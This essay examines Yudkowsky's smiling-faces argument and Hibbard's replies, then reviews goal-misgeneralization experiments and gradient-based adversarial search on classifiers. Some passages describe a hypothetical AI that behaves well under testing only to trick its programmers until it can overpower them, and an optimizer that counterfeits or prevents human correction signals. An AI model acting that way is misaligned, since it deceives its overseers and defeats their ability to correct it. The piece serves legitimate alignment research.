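To conclude that a machine would fill a galaxy with something, Yudkowsky must also assume that the machine is a maximizer, meaning that it steers toward whatever its learned concept rates highly and it can make with few resources. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) defined an optimization process as a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces". He compared it to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, where he can't predict the turns but can predict the destination. Likewise, someone who knows what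 a maximizer's score rewards can predict the kind of outcome it will reach without knowing the steps it will take.

This premise involves only optimization pressure, and it becomes stronger once we count the resources needed to make each thing. In best-of-n selection, a mistake has to outscore everything else to win reliably. A machine that adds up scores over everything it makes will instead favor whatever gives the most score for the resources used. Suppose a molecular smiley face weighs a billionth of a gram, which is far heavier than most molecules. The mass of one 70-kilogram person would then make 70 trillion of them. Even if the detector gave each one only a thousandth of the score of a real smile, together they would score 70 billion times as much as the person's smile.

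The calculation assumes that the machine adds up scores. Averaging them would remove the reward for increasing the number of faces alone. Hibbard listed the conditions for a fair test of his ideas in June 2006, and one was that the machine combine people's happiness by averaging or a similar method. But if the detector mistook each smiley face for a person and scored it above the average person, making more smiley faces would still raise the average.

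### The two datasets

Yudkowsky's toy example leaves out the maximizer and shows only that training labels don't determine how to classify new cases. The eleven items the AI encounters after training are one smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces.

There are 2^11, or 2,048, ways to sort the later items, and all of them are consistent with the training labels. Most are perverse, such as those that count one new cat as a smile but not the other. If the learner sorts smiles, frowns and cats as it did in training and treats all items of one kind alike, only the three new kinds are left to decide, which gives 2^3, or eight, possible sortings. Yudkowsky shows the one that counts none of the new kinds as smiles and the one that counts only the molecular smiley faces. Another counts galaxies as smiles.

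An earlier version of the example appears in an email Yudkowsky sent on 12 June 2006, which Hibbard keeps on his website. Its twelve negative items were dogs, cats, boats and a car. None was a frown, so a detector of human faces in general would have fit the labels as well as a detector of smiles. The 2008 version fixed that weakness by adding frowns, but neither version labelled any galaxies, nanofactories or smiley faces, so the labels still allow the same eight ways of sorting them. Labelling more items of familiar kinds can greatly improve a classifier without settling the cases Yudkowsky was worried about.

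In the essay, the AI "grows up into a superintelligence, and encounters this data". The word "encounters" suggests plain shift, as though the smiley faces already existed and the machine came across them. The dependence test gives a different result for each new kind of item. If the machine had learned the other concept, the galaxies would still be there. It might well have built the nanofactories too, because they are useful for making almost anything. They are therefore a self-induced shift without pressure toward the concept's errors. The molecular smiley faces would not exist, because a machine that didn't count them as smiles would have no reason to make them.

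The word makes more sense if the machine encounters designs rather than finished objects. A capable planner scores many designs before it builds anything. The designs it considers depend on its abilities, not on what it has learned to call a smile, so a planner with either concept could consider a molecular smiley face. As the machine becomes more capable, it considers new designs, which is a distribution shift. It then uses the learned concept to choose among them, which is optimization pressure.

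### Why the error survives until it is too late

Retraining can't fix the error early, because a young AI can't yet make the molecular smiley faces that people would need to correct. In the chapter, Yudkowsky says that during development the AI may be able to produce smiling faces only by doing the tasks people give it. In his email of 6 June 2006, which Hibbard also posted, he argued that by the time the AI has other ways to produce them, its makers' "frantic frowns" count for little against a vast number of molecular smiley faces. The AI may still register the frowns as bad.

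The same idea appears in his messages at least as early as May 2003. In a message that Hibbard quoted the next day, Yudkowsky criticized the use of happy faces, voices and body language as a machine's goal, writing that "tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy that goal. The machine would seem to work as long as it lacked the physical ability to replace people with mannequins or calculated that it couldn't win the resulting fight. This argument relies on what a maximizer would do with a score and when it would become able to do it. The passage doesn't include the tank story or any mention of training photos that differ from later ones.

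The two explanations in that message have different consequences for testing. If the machine behaves well only because it cannot yet make mannequins, its behavior shows what it does at its current level of ability. If it is waiting until it can win, its behavior during testing is part of its search for a high score, and a longer test at the same level of ability would reveal nothing more. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay argued that the second explanation should dominate once the machine can understand its situation. It would then behave well mainly to trick its programmers, because the smiles it could get by pleasing them would be trivial next to those it could manufacture later.

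### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard thought that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would not make the mistake. On 5 June 2006, he wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would be possible to build a system that recognized human expressions more accurately than people do. Two days later, he asked Yudkowsky whether learning by reward was supposed to fail at intelligence, or could succeed at intelligence and still fail at friendliness. Hibbard considered the tank network unintelligent. In his public reply, he added that people can train even simple neural networks to distinguish tiny smiley faces from human faces.

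Yudkowsky answered on 12 June that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as intended. A program can tell a photo of a tank from a photo of an empty forest by checking whether any pixel differs. To classify them as intended, it needs a rule that isn't in the pictures. As he put it in 2008, an image of 65,536 pixels has no 65,537th bit marking it as a positive example. He added that if the researchers in the tank story had wanted a weather detector and the network had learned to detect tanks instead, they would have found that result just as stupid, although the photos and labels were the same. He concluded that more computing power wouldn't help, because a network the size of a planet could learn the same wrong rule from the same examples.

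This doesn't fully answer Hibbard, because he already used "accurate recognition" to mean recognition that agrees with people's. On 15 June, he restated his claim using Yudkowsky's suggested wording, "classify in the same way humans do". He argued that people agree on most classifications and depend on this agreement to understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. There would be borderline cases, but a molecular smiley face isn't one of them, since people are nearly unanimous about what counts as human.

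Hibbard's claim depends on how the engineers set up the reward, and his 2001 plan didn't meet the condition. Under that plan, a superintelligence's values come from a recognizer that simpler machines learned earlier and engineers then wired in. The superintelligence would surely learn what people mean by "smile", if only to predict what they say and do, but this wouldn't change the recognizer. Yudkowsky had made this point on 6 June, writing that the AI is the code, so nobody hands it the code to look over and return if the code does the wrong thing.

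By then Hibbard had given up hard-wiring. In a 2004 paper that he quoted to Yudkowsky, he proposed two continuous learning processes. The first learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the humans it currently recognizes. The second learns how to act, and is rewarded for the happiness that the first recognizes. He wanted them to run continuously because the world keeps changing, "especially under the influence of machine intelligence". Relearning is a sensible remedy for this self-induced shift, since people can label new kinds of cases as they appear.

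Yudkowsky thought the new design had the same flaw. In his 12 June email, he imagined tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", which the machine might count as human agreement. In the 2008 essay, the machine mass-produces things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. This objection is about optimization pressure. Engineers have replaced the learned concept, but the search now exploits the new concept's errors. The design also adds a weakness, because the machine accepts agreement only from those it already recognizes as human. If it mistook a speaker for a human, the speaker's approval would help confirm the mistake.

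Whether relearning would work depends on whether corrections arrive before the machine can make large numbers of whatever it wrongly approves of. Hibbard gave no reason to expect that they would, and Yudkowsky supported the opposite view with a scenario rather than a measurement. Hibbard's point about training networks to reject smiley faces has a similar limit. Engineers could include drawings of smiley faces in the training set today, without waiting for a machine to make molecular ones. That would probably be enough if smiley faces simply became more common. But if the machine searched for things the network approves of, this training would remove only one target. Yudkowsky's essay already names another, a tiny and very realistic sculpture of a human face.

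### A smile concept with no errors

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard has a perfect smile recognizer, which accepts every human facial expression Hibbard would call a smile and rejects all others. The machine seems to work while it is weak, because it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it is a superintelligence with its own nanotechnology, Yudkowsky writes, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing".

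In this case, the recognizer is right to accept the wired face, because it has a smiling expression. In the notation used earlier, the learned concept f equals the intended concept h, so the set D of disagreements is empty and there are none for a search to find. The bound of 2ε also holds, with ε equal to zero, but it only guarantees that the machine gets as many smiles as possible. This is causal Goodhart with a perfectly learned proxy, because people wanted happiness, and smiles are a sign of happiness only as long as nobody produces them by other means.

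In his chapter, Yudkowsky called such cases philosophical failures, in which the author is trying to build the wrong thing and would help nobody even if they succeeded. He labeled Hibbard's plan a technical failure and added that a project can fail in both ways. The machine that copies faces works exactly as designed, so its failure is philosophical.

Yudkowsky's case depends on taking the labels literally. If the people labeling the photos had meant "happy person" rather than "smile", accepting the wired face would be an error, and the recognizer would not be perfect. Hibbard wanted machines to value happiness and treated expressions as evidence of it, so he could reply that the "perfect" recognizer had learned the wrong concept.

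Robin Lee Powell, another participant in the 2006 discussion, objected that a machine rewarded for human happiness could leave people's pleasure centers switched on, a version of the problem that doesn't depend on faces. On 8 June 2006, Hibbard replied that the machine should value expressions of long-term life satisfaction, which people see in those who are active, who love and are loved, and who do meaningful work, but not in someone in drug-like ecstasy. He asked why a machine that recognized happiness and understood people as well as Powell did would do something to them that Powell could see they wouldn't want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, while the machine cared only about making them happy. Hibbard said that what people say is part of how they express happiness.

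Hibbard and Powell disagreed about whether happiness was the right target. Hibbard expected a good enough concept of happiness to include everything people care about, and Powell thought no concept of happiness would. Both were discussing a machine that had learned happiness correctly, so experiments that measure how often a classifier agrees with people can't settle the disagreement.

### The essays of 2007 and 2009

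Yudkowsky had already described a search without any learning in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, written in the autumn of 2007. He imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair uses one to get his mother out of a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so he selects her body using a photo and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

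The pump applies a simple kind of optimization pressure. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by the chance that the outcome avoids a reset, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. In Yudkowsky's example, if the pump resets time after 99 percent of heads and 1 percent of tails, a coin will land tails with odds of 99 to 1. If the chance of avoiding a reset rises tenfold with every 20 meters the mother travels, the pump multiplies the odds of an explosion that throws her 200 meters, relative to a rescue that carries her 20 meters, by a billion. Even if the explosion was a thousand times less likely to begin with, it becomes a million times more likely than the rescue.

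The example also covers attempts to fix the wish. If the man adds a rule against scattering the building, his mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. The pump has a Regret Button, and every wish automatically includes a strong preference for outcomes in which nobody presses it. As the man reaches for the button, a burning beam kills him. When a correction signal is part of the score, an optimizer can avoid the signal without fixing the problem that would prompt it. The worry about counterfeit agreement in Hibbard's later design is the same.

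The story doesn't depend on a difference between training and later use, because the man wrote the score himself and got what he specified. In a note dated May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to people citing the essay as a claim that superintelligent machines would struggle to understand or predict human values. He said it was about how complex those values are, which matters for what builders would have to get a machine to want. The note supports a similar reading of the dispute with Hibbard, in which the machine may know what people mean by a smile.

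In *Value is Fragile*, from January 2009, Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in reliable detail. In the central passage, which a reader quotes in a LessWrong comment thread headed *What is human morals and metamorals?*, he says the loss of any one of several dimensions of human value would ruin the future. One candidate is boredom, meaning not wanting to do the same thing over and over. A maximizer without it would search for good options only while searching was worthwhile, then repeat the best one it had found.

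The fragility in this essay comes from optimization rather than distribution shift. A list of values that omits boredom would match people's judgments about most choices they face, but the omission becomes disastrous when something pursues the list without limit. One commenter in the thread accepted that relentless optimization of an imprecise goal would probably produce a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if a single machine gained and kept an overwhelming advantage. If several powers had to compete, the commenter argued, none could pursue one goal so relentlessly. The objection applies equally to the smiling-faces scenario, which also requires a machine that nobody can stop.

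Another commenter compared human values to the scoring formula of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which he said had 8,000 parts. Someone who lost the formula could reconstruct an equally useful one from the aim of winning at chess. The reply was that for people, the many parts are themselves the aim. By proposing to reward agreement with humans, Hibbard was trying to supply a simple aim from which a machine could reconstruct the rest. Yudkowsky denied that any such aim would still produce the intended results under a strong search.

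### Three readings

Yudkowsky's own examples support different readings, because they combine the two failures differently.

| Example | Does a learned concept err? | Are the inputs unlike the training data? | Does a search select them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and weather | Yes | Yes | No |
| Terri Schiavo | The labels don't settle it | Yes | No |
| Molecular smiley faces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faces wired into a smile | No | Yes | Yes |
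| The Outcome Pump | Nobody trained one | There are none | Yes |

The first reading, that the argument is about distribution shift alone, fits Yudkowsky's wording but doesn't explain why the galaxy would fill with smiley faces in particular. If the machine merely came across a few and called them smiles, the mistake would be harmless. Yudkowsky's chapter describes a "huge context change" between the AI's development and its maturity, and his June 2006 email warns of an AI that enters a "drastically different context". The philosopher Colin Allen also read him this way. In his commentary on *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Allen defined technical failure as wrongly assuming that a system will work well outside the contexts it was tested in.

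A second reading is that optimization alone is enough to cause the failure. This fits the mannequins of 2003, the Outcome Pump and the copied faces, and it explains why Yudkowsky thought that no patch would work. But it can't account for the molecular smiley faces, because selection only picks from what its source supplies. Best-of-n selection from photographs of people would never return one, however large n was. The search has to reach new kinds of object first. The premises about training labels and human values would also have no role, although they take up most of the 2008 essay.

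Self-induced shift, the third reading, fits the scenario better, provided that the search directs the shift. A machine that changes its surroundings doesn't necessarily move toward its own mistakes, as the nanofactories show. Let A be the set of things the machine can make. At first, A contains nothing in D that yields more score per unit of resources than pleasing people does, so the machine behaves well. A expands as the machine's abilities grow, and the machine fails once A includes a member of D that yields more score per unit of resources than any genuine smile. The expansion of A is the shift, which would happen whatever the machine had learned, and the comparison of scores is the optimization pressure.

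If the argument were about shift alone, Hibbard could have answered it by showing that the recognizer outperforms any human on the faces a machine comes across. This condition implies that, for a machine that makes its own inputs, he would also have needed to show that the recognizer rejects every easily made imitation in A, including those nobody has thought to label, as soon as the machine can make them.

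## Tests on inputs that are merely new

To test distribution shift alone, experimenters need new inputs that nobody chose for their effect on the program. This is easy with game-playing agents, which are programs trained by reinforcement learning to pick actions. If two goals earn an agent the same reward in every training level, experimenters can test it in new levels where the goals require different actions and see which goal its behavior fits.

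### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game for measuring how well agents handle levels they have never played. A character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps.

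Because the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent that heads for that end earns the same rewards as one that seeks the coin. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level and got the coin only by accident.

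Low reward doesn't prove that an agent has the wrong goal, since an agent that dies at the first obstacle also misses the coin. Koch and colleagues therefore recorded a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and a failure of objective if it reached the end without getting the coin. By their definition, an agent has an objective if describing it as pursuing a goal helps to predict its behavior, even if its network contains no representation of that goal.

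Later researchers checked whether such agents aim at the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that their agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues compared a trained agent with a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 changed levels, and the simple program in 55.50 percent. They think the trained agent's small lead probably came from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Someone who saw only the 59 percent figure could easily think the agent was trying to get the coin and often failing.

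In a 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues added a formal way to tell the two failures apart. It compares two explanations of a recorded path: an agent was heading for some square on a grid, or a device was reacting to whatever lay in front of it by a fixed rule. When the path led straight to the square where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. When the path wandered at random until it met a memorized route, the probability was 0.0674. But the researchers had scripted these paths, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. For CoinRun, the evidence is still mostly the agent's visible behavior.

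Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the time. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it in the test. They published the failure rates only as a graph. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented the results online, and a reader estimated from the graph that 2 percent was enough to cut failures of objective to a third. He also noticed that failures of capability became more common, and guessed that these agents had learned that going right wasn't enough but weren't yet skilled enough to do anything more complicated.

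The 2022 version also examined the agent's network, which has one output that selects actions and another, called the critic, that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actions. Across 950 images, these estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The network had learned two different wrong concepts even though the rewards had been correct throughout. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to being at the wall, while the actions amounted to moving right.

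### Mazes, keys and chests

In one of Koch and colleagues' mazes, the reward was cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was moved to random places, the agent still went to the corner. The researchers suspect that the CoinRun and maze agents both learned to go to a position rather than an object because a position is simpler to act on.

A second maze removed that shortcut by putting the reward, a yellow gem, at a random spot in every training level. In the test, the agent could choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always went to the star. This is a mistake if the experimenters wanted gems but correct if they wanted yellow things, and the training rewards were consistent with both goals. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2006 about tanks and weather.

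The third game came from a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. An agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

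### Goal misgeneralization

Koch and colleagues first called these cases objective robustness failures but later adopted Shah and colleagues' term, goal misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, a model is capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task there much faster than they could train a model from scratch. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well there without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

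The definition applies only when the feedback during training was correct. A system that exploits a badly designed reward scores highly on that reward, but the CoinRun agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained with. Its low score is one sign that nothing selected the test levels for high reward.

Shah and colleagues' replication of CoinRun also varied the coin's position in training. Koch and colleagues had moved the coin in a small share of levels and let it land anywhere, whereas Shah and colleagues kept it within a fixed stretch at the right-hand end. A stretch covering the last 20 percent of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the test levels. With positions drawn in steps of 10 percent, the coin could be at 80, 90 or 100 percent of the level's length, so it was away from the end in about two-thirds of the training levels. In *coinrun videos*, a set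 of randomly selected recordings, the failing agent dodges monsters, reaches the end and stays there until time runs out, while the successful agent gets the coin.

The successful agent had never seen a coin in the first four-fifths of a level, so its training data fit both "go to the coin" and "go to the coin if it is in the last fifth, and otherwise run to the end". It learned the simpler concept, which was also the intended one. Yudkowsky's count of the concepts that fit a set of labels includes both, but the agent's inductive bias strongly favored one of them. The same kind of learner had failed in ordinary CoinRun, but it generalized well beyond its examples once the training data separated the two obvious goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

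Shah and colleagues also found a case that involved no reinforcement learning, in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. They gave it ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions with two unknowns. In each example, the computer asked for the value of each unknown and then gave the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had none, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions were to give the value once all variables were known. Every example had included a question, so the examples fit the rule "always ask something first" as well as the rule "ask for what is missing".

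Most of these cases were set up to fail, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so they can't be used to estimate how often goal misgeneralization happens. One failure that nobody designed involved an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. In training, it often had an expert partner to follow. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected penalties, even though its inputs included past rewards. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. This result is a small example of what Koch and colleagues had argued, that a capable system with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

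Real image classifiers have learned shortcuts much like the one in the tank story. Shah and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photo included a ruler, and a pneumonia classifier that gave more positive results for X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. In both cases, as in the story, the shortcut came from how people had collected the images.

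### Shifts that the agents caused themselves

In two of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent's own success changed its surroundings. In the first, monsters chase the agent, apples earn a reward, and a shield destroys any monster that collides with the agent. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was a good strategy. In 200-step games, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games did not have this problem.

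This is a self-induced shift without pressure toward the agent's errors under the dependence test. An agent with the intended goal also destroys the monsters and ends up in the same monster-free surroundings, but it then switches to apples.

The second game rewards an agent for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer remain. The agent keeps learning throughout. At first it chopped so clumsily that there were always plenty of trees, and chopping faster always brought more reward. As it improved, it cut down nearly all of them and got almost no reward for a long time before learning to leave some standing. In a version where trees could stop growing back altogether, they never recovered. An agent that had learned sustainable chopping from the start would have kept more trees standing, so here the new inputs do depend on the learned goal. Still, the agent cleared the ground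 as a side effect of chasing reward, not because it rated bare ground highly.

### Learning from the changed levels without reward

Armstrong and colleagues claimed to have solved the CoinRun problem with an agent called ACE, which uses a proprietary algorithm. Like other agents, ACE first trained with rewards on levels that had the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels without rewards, with the coin in random places, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. By comparing these images with the ones from training, the algorithm produced two candidate reward functions that both fit the original rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

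A person could then choose the right candidate by comparing an image that scored highly on each. ACE trained for another 100,000 steps on the changed levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. In 50,000 further levels, it got the coin 71.70 percent of the time. A version that maximized the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it 65.42 percent of the time. The simple program that always moved right got the coin by accident in 55.50 percent of levels. The best version did 16.2 percentage points better than that, but still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

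This result supports much of the argument that training labels don't settle new cases. ACE could not determine from the original levels which goal was right. It needed images from the changed levels to identify the two possible goals, and a person to choose between them. A single yes-or-no answer was enough because the algorithm had already narrowed the choice to two goals, one of which was correct. If the coin had been at the right-hand end in all 50 levels, the algorithm could not have used the images to tell the goals apart.

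The method is still useful if unlabeled examples of the new conditions are available in advance. A theater could photograph its actors under the new lights before relying on a smile detector. But nobody could have collected images of molecular smiley faces in 2008. The published evidence also covers only one game, and Armstrong worked for Aligned AI, a company with an interest in the result.

### How often training must tell the goals apart

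The CoinRun result suggests that a little variety in training helps a lot. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, examined how much is needed. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can do as well as possible on the wrong goal while doing badly on the right one.

Their first theorem shows why rare distinguishing levels may not help. Suppose that the total reward in any level is between 0 and 1, and that a share α of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal in those levels but plays the rest perfectly falls at most α short of the best possible average reward. Real training stops within some small ε of that best average, so it can stop at this agent if α is no larger than ε. If nearly all later levels are distinguishing, the same agent does badly in most of them.

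*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a more general lemma of the same kind. If training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the different one under new conditions. These results prove that the failure is possible but don't give its probability, which depends on the learner's inductive bias. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they did not model that bias.

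Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried zero and 100 percent. In two of the games, one with cheese in a corner and the other a version of keys and chests, ordinary training taught the agent the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 percent. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 percent was enough to keep the agent from learning to seek the dish. They describe 2 percent as enough in CoinRun, although by the online reader's estimate about a third of the objective failures remained at that level. Since the threshold differs tenfold between quite similar mazes, the CoinRun figure is a poor guide to other tasks.

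Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent does worst. An agent's regret in a level is the gap between the reward it gets and the most that any agent could get there. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. In their basic model, the agent sees the whole level, so a perfect agent would have zero regret everywhere. An agent whose worst-case regret is at most ε therefore gets within ε of the best possible reward in every level, no matter how common distinguishing levels become later.

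The results depended on how good the adversary was. The strongest version could edit levels and had the best possible score for each one. It prevented the failure in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000. When its edits could create distinguishing levels, it could prevent the failure even if the original training levels included none. Without the best possible scores, an adversary has to estimate them from the highest score the agent has reached in each level. In keys and chests, these estimates were so misleading that the level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary training.

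During training, the adversary applies optimization pressure because it picks levels according to the agent's weaknesses. The test levels come from a fixed generator, so the test involves only distribution shift. The method assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels the adversary finds. That is easy to arrange for cheese, but for a case like Terri Schiavo's, someone would first have to decide what the right answer is.

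### Goals given in words

Language-model agents usually get their goals as written instructions. *Technical Report* (2025) studied whether such agents keep their goals over a long task. The agents managed a simulated investment portfolio with competing goals, such as low emissions and high profits, and in some runs their goal was switched partway through. At the end, the researchers asked each agent to state its goal, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified the answers. In runs where goal switching was the only source of pressure, agents that didn't state the original goal alone nearly always stated a mixture of the original and competing goals. Only GPT-4o mini ever stated the competing goal alone.

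This study fits under distribution shift because the researchers did not choose the changes to expose errors in a particular agent. Unlike in CoinRun, the agents received the goal in words, so the study does not test concepts learned from labeled examples. Stated goals may also differ from actual behavior. The models named here are now about two years old.

### What moving the coin isolates

In CoinRun, the experimenters randomized the coin's position without searching for levels that a particular agent would get wrong. Agents trained with different numbers of moved coins faced the same kind of test levels, so the differences in their failure rates came from what they had learned, not from the levels they received.

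These experiments bear on Yudkowsky's first two premises, about the limits of testing and the number of concepts that fit the same examples. They confirm that a system can do nearly perfectly in training and still pursue something else once conditions change, and they show that the remedy can be simple if someone knows which difference to include in training. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is anticipating all the relevant differences. In their example, a social scheduler trained before the Covid pandemic might learn to book restaurants because Alice always met her friends there, although the intended goal was to arrange meetings wherever she preferred.

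The concept of a coin is too simple to test Yudkowsky's third premise, that people consult their values when they extend a word to unfamiliar cases. Everyone agrees about whether a character has touched a coin, without having to weigh moral considerations. Testing the premise requires a system that can judge cases involving murder, consent or happiness.

### Language models' verdicts on the cases of 2008

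Large language models made such tests easy, because people can describe a case and ask the model to judge it. Matthew Barnett drew on this in a 2023 essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had long treated producing a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones as people would as a hard problem. Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, came close to being such a function, so this part of the problem had turned out easier than they had suggested. He did not claim that they had predicted advanced AI would fail to understand people, or that the problem of making an AI pursue good outcomes was solved.

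Yudkowsky replied that getting a concept into a machine's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences, and that his arguments had always been about preferences. He made much the same distinction in his May 2024 note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

A similar dispute arose in the comments on *Magical Categories* some sixteen years after Yudkowsky published it. A commenter bet that a language model would classify the molecular smiley face correctly, tested one, and reported that it did. He concluded that Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about inductive bias, and that counting the possible concepts was either a bad argument or an irrelevant one.

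Another commenter replied that training had rewarded the model for answers that people rate highly. A system that cared only about ratings would also give the right answer, so giving it doesn't show that the model cares about anything else. Defenders of the first commenter replied that a model can't know which answers people will rate highly without learning where people draw the line. Others thought this missed the point, because the 2008 argument was about a very able machine, which would be able to work out what people like. People also disagreed about whether current training produces systems that seek ratings at all.

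Yudkowsky's essay gives both sides some support. It describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of a category like "good", which no training data can fully specify. If that was the problem, the models' verdicts are evidence against his view and for Hibbard's expectation that a capable machine would learn to classify as people do. But the essay's examples are pictures labeled only "alive" or "dead", whereas the text that language models learn from includes people's arguments about comas, consent and life support. That text contains the moral considerations missing from the pictures of Ancient Greeks. The verdicts are therefore good evidence that some training data can convey much of a value-laden concept, but weak evidence about what a classifier would learn from a few hundred labeled photos.

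In Shah and colleagues' terms, the reply about caring is that a correct verdict is evidence of a capability, and goal misgeneralization is by definition a case in which the capability is present but the behavior serves another goal. CoinRun may be a small-scale parallel. jbkjr and Langosco report that an earlier analysis of a CoinRun agent had found a part of the network that responded to coins in ordinary levels. The agent still ran past coins in the changed levels. The parallel is imperfect because the coin detector no longer showed up clearly once the coin had moved, and they call these findings somewhat inconclusive. A reader also pointed out that the changed levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the images were less familiar to the agent than the experimenters had realized.

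The smiley face is also no longer a new case. People have discussed it online since 2006, usually along with the answer, and they wrote about Terri Schiavo for years. The web text used to train a language model probably includes both discussions. A better test would use cases that people invented after the model's training data ended and judged before seeing the model's answers.

A perfect score on such a test would only show how the model handles new cases that a person chose without regard to what the model overrates. It wouldn't show how the model handles cases found by searching for high ratings. A model might agree with the intended concept on 1,000 cases drawn fairly from some source. If a system then drew 1,000 more from that source and kept the one the model rated highest, the earlier agreement wouldn't guarantee that the model was right about that case.

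This matters for Barnett's argument because he was interested in a function that people could use. If engineers used the model's verdicts as the score for a powerful optimizer, they would be following Hibbard's 2001 plan with a much better recognizer, and the optimizer would choose the cases the model judges.

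## Tests on inputs found by searching a classifier

Image classifiers are convenient for studying optimization pressure because anyone with a copy of the network can calculate how to change an image to raise its score. Since 2013, researchers have repeatedly found that networks that label nearly all ordinary photos correctly still make errors that a short search can find. They disagree about what causes these errors and whether better training can remove them.

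### How the search works

A color photo 224 pixels on a side is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. A classifier uses this list to compute a score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. During training, a procedure calculates the gradient, which is how much a small increase in each weight would improve or worsen the answer. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that the same calculation works if the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary. The gradient is then how much a small increase in each pixel number would raise or lower the score for a class such as "smile".

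Gradient ascent uses these slopes to change the image:

1. Choose a starting image and a target class.
2. Run the network and calculate the slope of the target's score for every pixel value.
3. Slightly raise the values with positive slopes and lower those with negative slopes.
4. If the new image breaks a rule, such as a limit on how far it may differ from the original, move it back to the nearest image that obeys the rule.
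5. Repeat until the network assigns the target class with the desired confidence.

A network can be almost unaffected by random noise and still give a completely different answer when a search chooses the direction of each change, even if the changes are the same size. Suppose that changing any one input value by 0.01 moves the score for a class by only 0.0001. If the search changes all 150,528 values by 0.01, each in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 15 points. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04. In most classifiers, each extra point multiplies the odds of the class by about 2.7, so the search multiplies the odds by more than three million, while the random changes alter them by about 4 percent.

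The example treats the slopes as constant, but in a real network they change. That is why step 5 recalculates them, and why many small steps usually work better than one large one.

### Small changes to real photos

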